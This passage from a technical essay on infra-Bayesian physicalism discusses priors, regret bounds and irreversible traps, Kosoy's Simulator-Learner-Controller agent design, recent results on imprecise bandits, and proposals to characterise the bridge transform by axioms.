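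A full theory would also allow infinitely many programs. Ogren expects the definitions to carry over smoothly, but Kosoy found that the obvious extension, which uses only the topology of Γ (roughly, which computational universes count as close to each other), has problems. Kosoy therefore keeps track of the separate programs and restricts the remappings. Each new output may depend on only finitely many old outputs, and each old output may affect only finitely many new ones. For example, a remapping may give every program the output of the next program on the list, but it may not copy the first program's output to all the others. With finitely many programs, the restriction excludes nothing, so the original definition is unchanged.

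### The missing prior

A prior for IBP has to favour short physical laws and to favour genuine links between physics and computation over contrived ones. Universes that don't run the agent have little influence on its policy, so the important comparison is among universes that do.

Some of those contain the agent for bad reasons. A hypothesis could state a few simple laws and then add the agent's source code as an extra clause. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests detecting this by measuring how many more bits it takes to describe the source code once the physical hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis already contains the code, the number is close to zero, and the agent's origin is contrived. If the agent evolved, or was built by engineers who evolved, the laws alone provide little information about its code, so the number is large.

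Kosoy has also sketched a version of the oracle-machine prior that generates manifest sets directly. The machine can look up program outputs in two computational universes, the correct one and a candidate, and decides whether the candidate belongs to the manifest set. It may exclude the candidate only if it has looked up some program whose output differs between the two. A machine that simulates a world with a calculator might look up 7×9, find 63 in one universe and 42 in the other, and exclude the second. A machine that simulates a world with only a sticker does not need to look up the product.

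The rule keeps the machine from excluding universes arbitrarily, but it doesn't require the machine to look anything up. A machine that multiplies 7 by 9 itself produces the same display and excludes no universes. This is the rival hypothesis from the previous section, in which the laws of physics include the multiplication, and the sketch gives no way to keep its weight low.

The prior also has to be usable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* seeks one that is rich enough to describe the real world, yet lets an agent find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time. Solomonoff's prior fails because its programs can run arbitrarily long or never halt. Hypotheses with a short list of states are easy to work with but too crude, since even a hundred objects with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. The paper therefore seeks languages that build large models out of small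 parts, such as "string machines", which wire simple automata together as in a circuit diagram. It lists finding a physicalist prior with these properties as an open problem.

### Regret and irreversible mistakes

In learning theory, an agent's regret is its expected total loss over T rounds minus the lowest total it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds whichever hypothesis is true. If the bound is √T, for example, average regret per round is at most 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. With any bound that grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round from not knowing the truth approaches zero as T grows.

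Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, rule out such a bound. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, and either door locks behind it. In one world, door A leads to a loss of 0 in every round and door B to a loss of 1. In the other world, the losses are swapped. Over T rounds, an agent that picks A has a regret of T in the second world, and one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both. No algorithm can get below T/2 in both worlds, because the agent learns which world it is in only by going through a door, and then it can't go back. The standard bounds assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not be able to.

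Kosoy proposes giving up on guarantees that the agent will learn which physical universe it is in, and having it learn facts about computable mathematics instead. If a computer runs a program and the result is disappointing, it can run another. The agent starts with a fixed prior about physics but doesn't know everything the prior implies. As it learns more mathematics, it gets better at working out which plan is best under that prior.

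The proposed agent has three modules. The Simulator is a computer that can run any program. The Learner starts and stops programs on the Simulator and receives the results. The Controller is another computer, connected to the agent's sensors and motors. During training, the Learner experiments on the Simulator and finally writes a program for the Controller. During deployment, the Controller runs that program in the outside world.

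A rover might drive into a crater and never get out. The Learner can simulate thousands of drives over the kinds of terrain its prior allows and find that a detour has a lower expected loss than the direct route. It makes its mistakes inside the Simulator and never learns during training whether there really is a crater.

Kosoy's criterion for success compares the Learner with the best policy at each length of training τ, from 0 up to N − 1. In simplified form, it requires

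Σ loss(τ) ≤ Σ [best(τ) + e(τ) ε(N)],

where both sums run over τ. Here best(τ) is the lowest loss any policy could achieve after training of that length, e(τ) is the highest probability the agent's beliefs allow that the universe runs a copy that has followed the training procedure so far, and ε(N) shrinks to zero as N grows. The factor e(τ) makes the test stricter for an agent that is unlikely to exist. If e(τ) is never above 0.001, the average shortfall may be at most 0.001 × ε(N). Without it, such an agent could pass while choosing badly, since its choices would hardly affect the expected loss.

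The Learner may choose its experiments at random. If its schedule were fixed, the worst case could include mathematics that looks harmless on exactly the programs it tests and differs everywhere else.

The criterion ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, including any suffering in the simulations. Kosoy defends this by arguing that a fair test judges an agent by its decisions, not its private thoughts. Kosoy also thinks a dangerous program inside the Simulator is unlikely to learn how to attack other computers, because the Learner receives no outside observations during training.

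This proposal deals with traps by weakening the guarantee. An ordinary regret bound guarantees good results in the true environment, whereas Kosoy's criterion guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its prior about physics allows it to plan. If that prior is badly wrong, the rover may still end up in the crater. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* itself criticizes AIXI because doing well on average over many possible universes does not ensure doing well in the actual one, and the same objection applies to the physical side of Kosoy's criterion. The criterion is also only a definition so far, without an algorithm that provably meets it.

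### Results for infra-Bayesian agents

Researchers have proved regret bounds for a simpler kind of infra-Bayesian agent, in a setting Kosoy introduced in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms. In the imprecise version, each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set in each round. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis.

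*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a general theory that also covers tasks with several steps. Its bounds aren't exact, but they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as T, the number of rounds, raised to some power below one. For tasks with a short list of states, the paper lowered the known growth rate from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. However, the paper's algorithm doesn't run in a reasonable time.

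*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis links the arm to the average outcome by linear equations. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations it considers possible. It picks the arm with the best prospects on that assumption, plays it repeatedly, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls too far outside. It has to do this only about log T times. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of a T^(2/3) version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved the rate to the best possible, √T up to logarithmic factors.

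Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard. These problems don't involve the bridge transform, which a physicalist agent would have to compute as well.

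*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which the state never changes. In the main experiment, one of two arms gives a reward more often, but in a "risky" world that arm occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had to assign that a probability.

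| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian rows are for agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but its caution lost it a lot of reward when the world was almost certainly safe. The arm that causes large losses also isn't a trap in Kosoy's sense, because the agent can continue and choose differently afterwards. The same agent chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, but the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to T.

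The agents in this work from 2024 to 2026 are all Cartesian, not physicalist. They choose arms and see outcomes, and their hypotheses contain no programs or manifest sets. The results show that agents can learn under Knightian uncertainty, which IBP requires. Kosoy's alignment protocol also requires an agent to learn which computations its universe runs, and the results don't show that this is possible.

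A theory of learning for physicalist agents may not come soon. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, lists three main focus areas for the research group CORAL: learning that exploits how the world is built from parts, agents that learn by running programs, and interactions among several agents. The work on agents that run programs overlaps with the design of the Learner, but learning for physicalist agents is not on the list.

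### Characterising the transform by axioms

Even an agent that learned perfectly would depend on the bridge transform being the right definition. Ogren proposes listing properties that any such transform should have and proving that exactly one transform has them all. That transform might be one of the two existing versions, which would give people more confidence in it, or a new one.

The properties used earlier to check an answer are obvious candidates for axioms, but the crude rule that counts every program as realised has them too. The list therefore needs another axiom that excludes this rule, such as one requiring that a program can be unrealised if the physics does not depend on it.

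Choosing between properties that conflict is harder. As the sealed box showed, a transform that recognises a working display can't both behave well under finer descriptions and rule computations out. Anyone writing a list of axioms would have to choose between these properties, and there is not yet a theory of learning that might show which one an agent can do without.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses a similar case, the theorems that derive expected utility from a few assumptions about rational preference. Kosoy treats them as evidence for expected utility, not proof, and gives more weight to the theory that people have since built on it. By that standard, a uniqueness theorem for the bridge transform would help, but a regret bound for a physicalist agent would count for more.
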